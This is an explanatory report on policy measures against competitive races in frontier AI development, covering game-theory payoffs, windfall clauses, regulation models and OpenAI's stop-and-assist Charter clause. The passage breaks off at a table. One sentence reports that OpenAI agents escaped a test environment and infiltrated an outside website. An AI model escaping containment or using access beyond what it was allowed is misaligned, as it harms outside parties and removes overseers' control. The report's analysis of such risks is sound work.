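# Measures aimed at competition in AI development: what has been tried and what resulted

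## Why competition itself might call for measures

An AI race is a rivalry in which each developer or state gains by moving faster and fears losing if it takes more care. The companies at its centre are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, while governments compete for economic and military advantage. Most work on AI safety tries to make a particular system less dangerous, but a smaller group of measures is aimed at the rivalry itself. These measures rest on the disputed claim that competition can push careful people into risks that none of them wants to take.

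### The race as a collective action problem

Economists call a situation a collective action problem when everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party expects to do better for itself by not cooperating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI. In the paper, a company "cooperates" when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and the study of social effects, and "defects" when it lets that investment drop. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete with each other. For example, two developers can follow the same testing standard while competing to build the better model.

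Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and whoever finishes first gets the largest reward. If one of them moves staff and computing time from testing to development, its chance of winning rises and its rivals' chances fall, so the rivals cut their own testing to catch up. Once all of them have done this, they are in much the same order as before, but their systems are more dangerous. This is a race to the bottom, in which each party cuts safety because it expects the others to. In the worst case Askell and colleagues describe, the companies cut safety so far that winning is barely worth anything even to the winner.

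Competing developers might all keep building AI even if none of them is reckless. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each might think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should continue.

The argument holds only if being first is worth a good deal and care takes time. Being first may not be worth much, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait for clearer regulation, and Askell and colleagues concede that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Drug companies also gain from early release, yet they do not generally race to the bottom. According to the same paper, the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have already made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. If that is right, the trouble with AI is that those pressures are still weak, and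 a measure can try to supply them.

It is harder to establish how far real developers behave this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the incentive in a game where people chose between safe and unsafe development. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind leaned more strongly towards the unsafe choice. The game made unsafe development faster, however, so the result shows how people react to such a structure but not whether AI companies are in one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects need to be established case by case.

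### Measures against a hazard and measures against competition

If a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, its developer can add a filter that blocks such questions. The filter is a measure aimed at a hazard, because it makes one system less dangerous. But it may also block some harmless questions from biologists, and a rival may drop its own filter to win those customers. The first developer would then have a reason to loosen its filter. A more accurate filter would weaken that reason but not remove it. A rule that requires every developer to keep a filter, with a penalty large enough to cancel the gain from dropping it, is a measure aimed at competition.

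A measure is aimed at competition if it would lower risk even if no safety technique improved. The rule meets this test because more models would keep their filters, even though the filters would be no better. The filter alone does not, though a good filter might prevent more harm than a badly enforced rule. The test determines what evidence to look for. We can judge a filter by counting the dangerous answers that get through, but to judge the rule we need to know whether developers kept their filters when dropping them would have benefited them.

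Some measures are only partly aimed at competition. Joint safety research is mostly meant to produce better techniques, but Askell and colleagues argue that it also lets each company see what the others are working on, a benefit that would remain even if the research failed.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe. The others are malicious use, in which people deliberately do harm with AI; organizational risks, meaning accidents inside the organizations that build and run the systems; and rogue AIs, which escape human control. The race is the structural risk among the four, because it can arise even though it serves nobody's interest. It also increases the other three risks. For example, a company in a hurry might spend less on information security and let a model leak to someone who wants to do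 harm.

They also argue that a state's military leaders might accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of weaponized AI if the leaders believed that holding back meant a 99 percent chance of losing a war. These figures are illustrative.

Hendrycks and colleagues use cases from older industries to argue that competition can lead companies to neglect safety. Under pressure from imported cars, Ford planned the Pinto in only 25 months and delivered it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, hurrying to match Airbus, tested a new flight-control system inadequately, and 346 people died in two crashes. At Bhopal in India in 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands after the company had cut maintenance and training as profits fell. These cases make the argument plausible, but they don't show how often competition has this effect. The same paper also cites the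 Challenger space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor, which both failed in 1986. Neither project was under much competitive pressure, so ending a race would not prevent accidents of that kind.

The paper attaches six remedies to the AI race, and they don't all pass the test.

| Remedy | What Hendrycks and colleagues propose | Lower risk with no better technique? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Regulators hold every developer to a common standard, and write it before a disaster | Yes, if cutting corners costs a company its sales |
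| International coordination | States make informal agreements, standards or treaties, preferably with checks and enforcement | Yes, because each state has less fear that others will undercut it |
| Public control of general-purpose AI | Nations develop advanced AI in one joint project, as they do particle physics at CERN | Yes, if the main rivals join |
| Data documentation | Companies report and justify the sources of their training data | Partly; somebody has to act on the reports |
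| Human oversight of AI decisions | People keep the final say over key decisions, above all nuclear launch | Yes, where rivals hold to it together |
| AI for cyberdefense | Defenders use AI to detect intruders and malicious programs | No, this is a better technique |

### What makes rivals likelier to cooperate

Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make it more likely that rival companies will both take care. Four are payoffs, meaning what a company expects to gain or lose depending on its own actions and its rival's. The fifth is trust, the company's estimate of how likely its rival is to take care.

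High trust can come from openness. A developer that lets outsiders into its laboratory, or explains why it released one model and held back another, gives its rivals some reason to expect it to be careful. Low exposure means that a company loses little if it turns out to be the only careful one. Customers who pay more for safer products reduce exposure, because the careful company earns something back whether or not its rivals follow. Low advantage means that a company gains little by cutting safety while its rival keeps to the standard. A fine for skipping tests reduces that gain, while a close race increases it, because even a small cut can decide who leads when two developers are level.

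The last two conditions concern shared outcomes. Shared upside is the value to everyone when all developers take care, and joint projects in health or sustainability can raise it. Shared downside is the cost to all of them when nobody does. For example, an anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts that treats competitive dynamics as a risk in its own right, said developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, because of the public and regulatory backlash. The more firmly developers believe that one company's accident would hurt them all, the less they will want a situation in which nobody takes care.

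Trust and payoffs can raise or lower each other. Companies tend to return the trust or suspicion their rivals show them. Repeated dealings discourage cheating, because a company that cheats has to face the same rivals again. This restraint weakens if one leap in capability could settle the race.

Experience in other industries suggests that goodwill needs to be backed by enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation schemes, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice, and Responsible Care in the chemical industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is its agreement with a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful sanctions. The regulator thus helped meet one of the five conditions by keeping the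 advantage of cheating low.

Two simplifications limit the model. It allows companies only to cooperate or defect, when in practice they can take more or less care. It also assumes that each company can see what the other is doing, but a developer may be unable to tell whether a rival has kept its word. Most agreements between rivals therefore need verification, a way for one party to check that another is complying.

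### The case for leaving competition alone

Anyone designing a measure aimed at competition in AI has to show that the public is harmed by what developers cut to compete, not only that the developers are caught in a race none of them likes. A price war is also a collective action problem, since every seller would be better off if all kept prices high but each gains by undercutting the rest. Customers benefit from the lower prices, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to keep prices high.

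Competition can also spread power. In an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that no technology can align with everybody's conflicting values at once. "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence," he wrote, as quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land. On this view, safety comes from a balance of power among many developers, and a measure that makes the leading developers act together weakens that balance. Others suspect the leading developers' motives. The French technology site Clubic reported in September 2026 that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and wanting an antitrust exemption as a pretext for a cartel.

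That objection is strongest against agreements on development speed or release dates, and much weaker against a common minimum standard. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that companies can work together on safety without sharing prices or business plans, as long as someone supervises them. But a standard that only rich companies can afford to meet would protect the leaders from newcomers.

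The argument that competition rewards safety is the most far-reaching, because if it is right, measures against the race are mostly unnecessary. Zuckerberg made this argument in a post on X on 15 September 2026, while rejecting calls for a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" and argued that a developer that neglects alignment will fall behind (TechCentral.ie, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). (Alignment means getting a system's goals and behaviour to match what people want from it.) He added that developers are liable for the harm their systems cause. His example was Meta's Muse system, which the company had held back for several months to work on safety and security without asking any rival to wait (Mathur 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

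Later events support his case. Muse came out in September 2026 and rose to the top of Apple's App Store. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 13 October Zuckerberg was claiming that Meta's newest models had reached the frontier. A delay of some months evidently did not ruin the company. But the account of what the delay achieved is Meta's own, and a company that sets its own waiting time can shorten it when a rival gets close.

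Some theory also supports his view. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which firms that build products on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. Competition among those firms generally raises investment in safety. But these firms are the model's buyers, not rival developers, and the analysis leaves out catastrophic risk. Shared danger may also keep developers from racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster and race perpetually if that risk is low but not if it is high. For this to restrain real developers, they would have to know that the risk was high.

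Zuckerberg's argument fails where the harm falls on people who are not customers. An agent that ignores its user's instructions will lose that user, but one that follows them perfectly can still hurt somebody else. A person who uses AI to make a sexual image of someone without their consent gets what he wanted while harming the victim. Courts may be content with the biased software they buy for pre-trial decisions, even though the defendants had no say in the purchase. Harm can also occur before there is a product to sell. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that hundreds of its agents had broken out of a test environment and infiltrated an outside website, which no customer could have prevented by choosing another product.

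Even customers who do bear the risk often can't judge it, any more than an airline passenger can inspect the flight software.

Liability is the stronger half of his argument because a bystander can sue, but it has limits familiar from other industries. A court can take no more from a company than the company has, so the company gives too little weight to the largest disasters. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to one defendant. Courts also award damages after the harm is done, as when a jury found Ford liable for the Pinto after people had died. The market and the courts therefore leave a gap in protecting outsiders from catastrophic harm, and six kinds of measure are meant to fill it.

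- A developer can promise to step aside, as OpenAI did in 2018 with its stop-and-assist clause, a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first.
- Developers can slow down, alone or on condition that rivals do the same, either by pacing (slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up) or by a coordinated pause, in which several of them stop specified work when an agreed trigger is met.
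- Governments can create an antitrust safe harbor, a rule or official statement that protects defined safety collaboration between competitors from competition-law liability.
- By voluntary pledge, companies can set a safety floor, a minimum standard that every competitor must meet so that none gains by going below it.
- Legislatures can write such a floor into law and bind the companies that would never have signed.
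- States can make agreements with one another, since, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes, regulation that restrains a race to the bottom at home is hard to extend across borders.

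## How each measure changes the incentive to race

Each of the six measures has to make taking care worthwhile for a developer that fears its rival won't. An invented example with two developers shows how large a fine or profit share must be to do this. Published models of AI races then show how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

### An invented race

Suppose two developers are racing to build the same system, and each must choose between careful and fast development. The winner gets 100 unless there is a disaster, in which case each developer loses 100. If both are careful, they have even odds of winning and a 5 percent chance of disaster. If both are fast, the odds are still even but the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If only one is fast, it wins 85 percent of the time and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

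When both developers are careful, 95 percent of races end without a disaster and each developer wins half of those, which is worth 47.5 on average. Subtracting 5 for the risk of disaster leaves 42.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| Expected payoff to a developer | Its rival is careful | Its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 0.95 × 0.50 × 100 − 5 = 42.5 | 0.80 × 0.15 × 100 − 20 = −8 |
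| It is fast | 0.80 × 0.85 × 100 − 20 = 48 | 0.75 × 0.50 × 100 − 25 = 12.5 |

If its rival is careful, a developer gets 48 by going fast and 42.5 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it gets 12.5 by going fast and −8 by being careful. Going fast is better in both cases, so both developers go fast and get 12.5 each, although each would get 42.5 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

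A developer that goes fast gains 5.5 if its rival is careful and avoids losing 20.5 if its rival is fast. Fear of being left behind is therefore a much stronger motive here than hope of getting ahead, so a measure that removes only that hope may not be enough.

### Sharing the prize

If the winner has to give the loser a share of the 100, nothing changes on average when both developers make the same choice, because each is as likely to give the share as to receive it. When only one is fast, each percentage point shared moves an average of 0.56 from the fast developer to the careful one, because 80 percent of these races end without a disaster and the fast developer's chance of winning those is 70 percentage points higher than its rival's. A share above about 10 percent outweighs the 5.5 a developer gains by being fast against a careful rival, which makes care the best reply to care. Above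 about 37 percent, the share also outweighs the 20.5 gained by being fast against a fast rival, so care becomes the best reply to either choice.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a proposal of this kind that O'Keefe and colleagues made in 2020. Developers that sign a windfall clause promise to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. A payment to the rival works better than a donation because it makes losing less bad as well as making winning less good, so the share donated may have to be larger. If the two developers in the example put no value on the donations, the winner would have to give away about 27 percent to make care each developer's best choice when the other is careful, and about 80 percent to make it the best choice whatever the other does.

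### Penalizing speed

A penalty for going fast has the same two thresholds. If the expected penalty is above 5.5, a developer's best reply to a careful rival is to be careful too, and above 20.5 being careful is best whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so with a 50 percent chance of detection the fine has to exceed 11 to meet the first threshold and 41 to meet the second. With a 10 percent chance it has to exceed 55 and 205 respectively, and the second figure is more than twice the prize. Better detection may therefore be more practical than a larger fine.

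Between the thresholds, it is stable for both developers to be careful or for both to go fast. If the expected penalty is 10 and both are careful, a developer that switches to going fast gets 38 instead of 42.5. If both are going fast, a developer that switches to being careful gets −8 instead of 2.5. At this penalty, being careful is the better choice only if a developer is at least 70 percent sure that its rival will be careful too. At an expected penalty of 16, it needs to be only 30 percent sure. Trust and verification therefore decide the outcome when a measure is only moderately strong, and the same is true of profit shares between 10 and 37 percent.

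### A third developer outside the agreement

Now suppose the two developers have agreed to be careful, but a third has not signed and goes fast. If the outsider wins 74 percent of the time and each signatory 13 percent, with the chance of disaster still at 20 percent, a signatory that keeps the agreement has an expected payoff of −9.6. If that signatory also goes fast, it and the outsider each win 46 percent of the time and the chance of disaster rises to 25 percent, but its expected payoff rises to 9.5. A signatory now gains 19.1 by breaking the agreement, instead of 5.5.

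An expected penalty above 19.1 would still keep the signatories to the agreement, but each would expect to be worse off under it, and the chance of disaster would be 20 percent instead of 5. Profit sharing would not keep them to the agreement. Even if they split the winnings equally, they would do better as a pair if one of them went fast, because this raises their combined chance of winning from 26 to 54 percent.

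As a partial solution, Bova and colleagues suggest that the windfall clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that nobody risks being bound while a rival is free. But a single holdout can then prevent it from ever taking effect.

### What the six measures change

Each measure acts on a different part of the example. Slowing down appears twice in the table because its effect depends on whether the rival's behaviour matters.

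| Measure | What it changes in the example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping aside for a rival (the stop-and-assist clause) | One developer leaves the race, so the other can be careful without losing | The developer that leaves has to give up its own chance of winning |
| Slowing down alone | One developer accepts −8 instead of 12.5 if its rival stays fast | The rival has to follow by choice |
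| Slowing down on condition that rivals do | Cheating leads to 12.5 instead of 48 once the rival responds | The rival has to notice before the cheat has a decisive lead |
| Antitrust safe harbor | No payoff directly, but developers can make agreements and check on each other | Developers have to want an agreement |
| Voluntary safety floor | Breaking a public promise costs reputation, and signing may raise trust | The loss of reputation has to exceed 5.5 |
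| Legal safety floor | Every developer within the law's reach faces an expected penalty | Regulators have to detect violations |
| Agreement between states | Foreign developers no longer stay outside | States have to be able to check on each other |

### Enmity, information and the number of developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The chance of disaster is then 1 − s, using the winner's s. Each team has some enmity, e, towards its rivals, ranging from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are random, between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is high, capability matters more to winning than reducing safety does.

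Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level s times the enmity e. With n teams, there is a 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway, in which case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving e to 0.5 reduces it to zero for two teams.

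Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows how capable the others are, the chance of disaster in the same cases rises to 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. The leading team's level of safety is proportional to its lead, so when two teams learn that they are close, the leader cuts safety to stay ahead.

This result assumes that teams choose once and never respond to one another, so it may not count against the openness that verification needs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any time and find instead that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival finds out. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that states compete less when they learn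 they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Any danger from openness in these models comes from knowing a rival's capability, not from knowing how carefully it tests.

Adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and beyond a critical number of firms they race even though they would on average lose by reaching AGI. But Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams reduces the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

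Competition can also delay a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may hold back to free-ride on a rival's experience. In that case, a measure that paid firms to wait would reward something they were already doing.

### How a windfall clause works in the model

Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause, under which the winner gives away part of the prize, to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The clause reduces the difference between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. If enmity is 0.8 and the best team leads by 0.3, with all capabilities known, that team's safety level is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If the teams pledge half the prize and value donated money at 60 percent of money they keep, enmity in effect falls to 0.5. The leader's safety level rises to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 62.5 to 40 percent.

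In this model, the clause has no effect if the teams put no value on the donations. It had an effect in the invented race because a disaster there made each developer lose 100 as well as the prize. A designer therefore needs to know whether a developer has anything to lose besides the prize, and whether it cares where the donations go.

The windfall clause is most attractive to firms when the race is most dangerous, and in many cases they benefit from signing before anyone knows who is ahead. It is harder to say whether the winner would pay, because a company with profits large enough to trigger the clause might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues raised this problem when they proposed the clause.

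*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes a voluntary fund, financed by gains from the race, that would speed up safety research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. In the model, the pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of leading are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within a middle range.

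### When regulation helps and when it harms

Regulating a race can do harm if the risk is low. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models players who move s times as fast if they ignore safety but may lose everything in a setback. When the final prize is close and large, the group does better with care only if the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/s.

Individual players are harder to persuade to be careful. Two players of the same type split the prize equally, but a reckless player wins all of it against a careful one. Summed across both types of opponent, a reckless player gets three times as much as a careful one. Players who imitate whoever earns most therefore become careful only when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3s).

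If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, regulation helps in this model when the risk from ignoring safety is between 33 and 78 percent. In that range, the group would benefit from care, but the players don't choose it. Above 78 percent, players are careful without regulation. Below 33 percent, regulation delays benefits that outweigh the risk. When the final prize is far off, earnings along the way matter more, and under some conditions the group gains from more risk-taking.

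The case against regulation at low risk depends on whose welfare is counted. In the basic model, a setback hurts only the player who caused it. Han and colleagues report much the same results when the racers share the damage, but they count only the racers' benefits. The case against regulating a race with a 30 percent chance of disaster looks much weaker if the disaster would harm people outside the race.

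### Leaders and laggards

A race can be more dangerous when one side is well behind than when the two are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge over time and decide when to deploy a risky technology. A state that is behind waits if it can tolerate losing or has little chance of winning. If it is desperate to win and its weaker technology might succeed, it deploys early despite the risk. Helping that state catch up can then reduce the risk, because it can get the same performance more safely.

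Making the technology safer can also increase the overall risk. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and the rival states are one step apart. If deploying the most powerful version available carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, both states hold off at first. If safety research reduces that chance to just under 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage and the overall risk rises. Less enmity never makes the race more dangerous in this model. The other results depend on disaster being worse than defeat and, in the main version, on technology becoming completely safe once a state has mastered it.

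*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a similar effect. In its illustrative scenario, three racing companies spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Requiring each to spend 25 percent on safety lowers that chance only to 54 percent, because the companies also put more computing power into capability research. A limit on capability research that applies to all three lowers the chance to 6 percent but lengthens the critical period of development from 18 to 69 months.

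Those figures come from a scenario, and the strength of the competition is also an assumption. It was set so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to capability research. The result therefore shows what would follow if competition were that strong.

### Whether fear of disaster is enough

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety knowledge. Both firms race when the risk is low, and a high risk rules out permanent racing. In the middle range, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the invented race with an expected penalty of 10.

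This middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Faster safety progress lowers both limits, so restraint becomes possible at lower risk. Within the range, pacing lasts only if each firm detects the other's cheating soon enough.

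*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that developers may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. In its model, a catastrophe hurts the leader and the follower equally, so the risk of catastrophe doesn't affect a developer's choice between going first and going second. The two models differ over how much one developer's restraint achieves. If a leader's pause lowers the danger immediately, fear of disaster can restrain the leader, but if a rival would soon create the same danger, the leader has little reason to wait.

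*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that supporters of racing overestimate the rewards. In the invented race, a developer that goes fast and provokes its rival into doing the same gets 12.5 instead of 48. It would have done better to stay careful if its rival would then have stayed careful too.

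### What the models leave untested

None of these models uses measured payoffs from real developers. Nobody knows what OpenAI or Google would give up by delaying a model for six months, or how much the delay would reduce the chance of a disaster, so nobody can say where the thresholds lie in practice. The models also treat each developer as a single decision-maker, although its researchers, managers and investors may want different things. Fines and pledges work as designed in the models, but governments may fail to collect fines and companies may abandon pledges.

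Experiments can at least test how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the planned comparison between risk levels did not support the idea that higher risk makes players more careful. This fits poorly with models in which the level of risk decides whether players take care. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development, which better fits the frustrated laggard described by Stafford and colleagues. Language models are a poor substitute for human players in this research because they followed extreme strategies in the same kind of game, while people varied more (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026).

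## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival

Of the six measures, only this one takes a developer out of the race. In April 2018, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit research laboratory, it published a statement of principles called the Charter. OpenAI wrote that it feared a late-stage race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

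The invented race shows why such a promise could work and why it is hard to carry out. When both developers go fast, each has an expected payoff of 12.5. Suppose one leaves and the other, now without a rival, is careful and runs only a 5 percent risk of disaster. The developer that stays then expects 90 and the one that leaves expects −5. Their combined payoff rises from 25 to 85, but the one that leaves is 17.5 worse off than if it had raced. A promised share of about 18 percent of the prize would make up for that loss. The Charter offers OpenAI no such payment, so the clause depends on OpenAI caring more about a safe outcome than about its own success.

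The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. To keep its promise to assist a rival, OpenAI would have to admit that it had fallen behind, even though its strategy is to lead.

### Who judges the conditions

OpenAI judges all of them. The Charter names no outside body and no procedure, and it defines only one of the important terms, AGI.

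"Value-aligned" is the vaguest condition. It could mean that a project wants AGI to benefit everyone, that no hostile government controls it, or that it shares OpenAI's views on who should have access to the technology. OpenAI would have to judge this from a project's ownership, stated mission and conduct, and people can interpret the same conduct in opposite ways. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the US government unfettered military use of its AI, and that OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War. One director might take Anthropic's refusal as proof of good values, while another might object to a company overruling an elected government. Any rival will differ from OpenAI in some way like this, so this condition is the easiest to use as an excuse to keep competing.

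There is better evidence on whether a project is "safety-conscious", such as how it tests its models, what accidents it has had and whether it has ever delayed a release. But the Charter sets no minimum standard and does not require the rival to be more careful than OpenAI. Stepping aside for a project that takes safety seriously but does less about it than OpenAI might increase the danger.

To decide whether a rival is "close to building AGI", OpenAI would have to apply the Charter's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Applying it would mean choosing whether to measure work by hours or by pay, and whether to count physical jobs. The rival must also be close before OpenAI is, so OpenAI would have to compare both companies' unreleased systems when it knows only its own.

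The example trigger, a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years, is a forecast. OpenAI might have to stop competing while the rival still had almost an even chance of not succeeding in that time. One forecaster could put the rival's chance at 40 percent and another at 60, and the outcome would not prove either of them wrong. The trigger also does not depend on OpenAI's own chance of success. A rival with a 55 percent chance would meet it even if OpenAI's chance were 70 percent, although the rival would then probably not get there first. Two rivals could also meet the trigger at the same time, and there is no rule for choosing between them.

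Even if OpenAI declared every condition met, the parties would still have much to negotiate. "Stop competing" could mean ending all research, ending only the largest training runs, or withdrawing products from sale. The parties would also have to agree how long OpenAI would stop and whether it could start again if the other project became careless, and the rival would have to want the help.

### What assisting could mean

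The simplest way OpenAI could help is to lend its safety researchers to the other project. However, it cannot make them work for a competitor, and employees who own OpenAI shares would be helping to reduce the value of those shares.

Computing power is harder to hand over. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, as Fortune (2025) reported. A rival could presumably use that capacity only with Microsoft's consent, and OpenAI would still owe the money.

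OpenAI could also share its model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a trained model can do, with the rival. This would transfer much of its progress at once, but it would also give thieves a second place to steal the weights from and might make the rival faster without making it safer. If the aim is to give the leading project more time for care, it would be better to share safety research, test results and accident reports.

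A merger would combine all of these and need the most permissions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI about its restructuring, the nonprofit that controls the company must approve any sale of its material assets and must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Competition authorities could still block the merger, since it would join two of the few companies at the frontier.

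Microsoft's contract rights are an obstacle to any form of stopping. For years, its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Under the October 2025 terms reported by Fortune, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until AGI was verified or 2030, whichever came first. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the AGI provision's history, wrote that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026. If OpenAI stopped competing while such rights were in force, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's discoveries, and the race might have as many competitors as before.

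Investors have also funded OpenAI as a competitor. In late 2024, the company raised $6.6 billion on terms that would have turned the money into debt if it had not restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). After the restructuring, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment (Mint, *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*).

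These investors have some power over the board. Shareholders can remove directors of the for-profit company by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that includes a former OpenAI employee and several advocacy groups. At the restructuring, the nonprofit held 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. If votes follow shareholdings, the other shareholders would need the support of the nonprofit or Microsoft to reach two-thirds. Microsoft's vote could therefore decide whether directors who chose to stop competing kept their seats.

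The nonprofit also has a financial reason to keep racing. It will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead it to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

### The merger talks of November 2023

The promise came closest to being tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. The board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November, and the talks took place that weekend.

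Most of what is known comes from testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member at the time of the talks, gave a deposition on 1 October 2025. He said that he had been very unhappy about the idea of merging with Anthropic and that the other directors were much more supportive. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that, according to Sutskever's testimony, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". The talks soon ended because of what Sutskever called "practical obstacles". The Marketing AI Institute speculates that these probably involved the two companies' agreements with their investors. It also reports that Helen Toner, another director at the time, publicly disputed what Sutskever had said about her role.

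The jury heard Toner's own testimony in 2026. The only detailed account of what she said about the merger is Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a summary of a news story. It describes a late-night call about a merger in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have led OpenAI. Toner saw the merger as one of several difficult options at a time when OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign. Mira Murati, the head of technology, testified that the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

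On these accounts, the directors were trying to save a company in crisis. They had not concluded that Anthropic was about to build AGI, so the talks did not test the clause's trigger. The attempt at a merger, the most complete form of assistance, failed within days even though most of the board was reportedly willing and Anthropic was interested. Altman soon returned as chief executive, and Toner later left the board. A promise that takes months of negotiation to carry out is unlikely to work if the first attempt starts in an emergency.

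### Applying the clause to autumn 2026

If OpenAI's directors had asked in autumn 2026 whether Anthropic met the conditions, an outsider could have checked some of the evidence, but not enough to give them an answer.

| Condition | What an outsider could check | What only OpenAI could declare |
|---|---|---|
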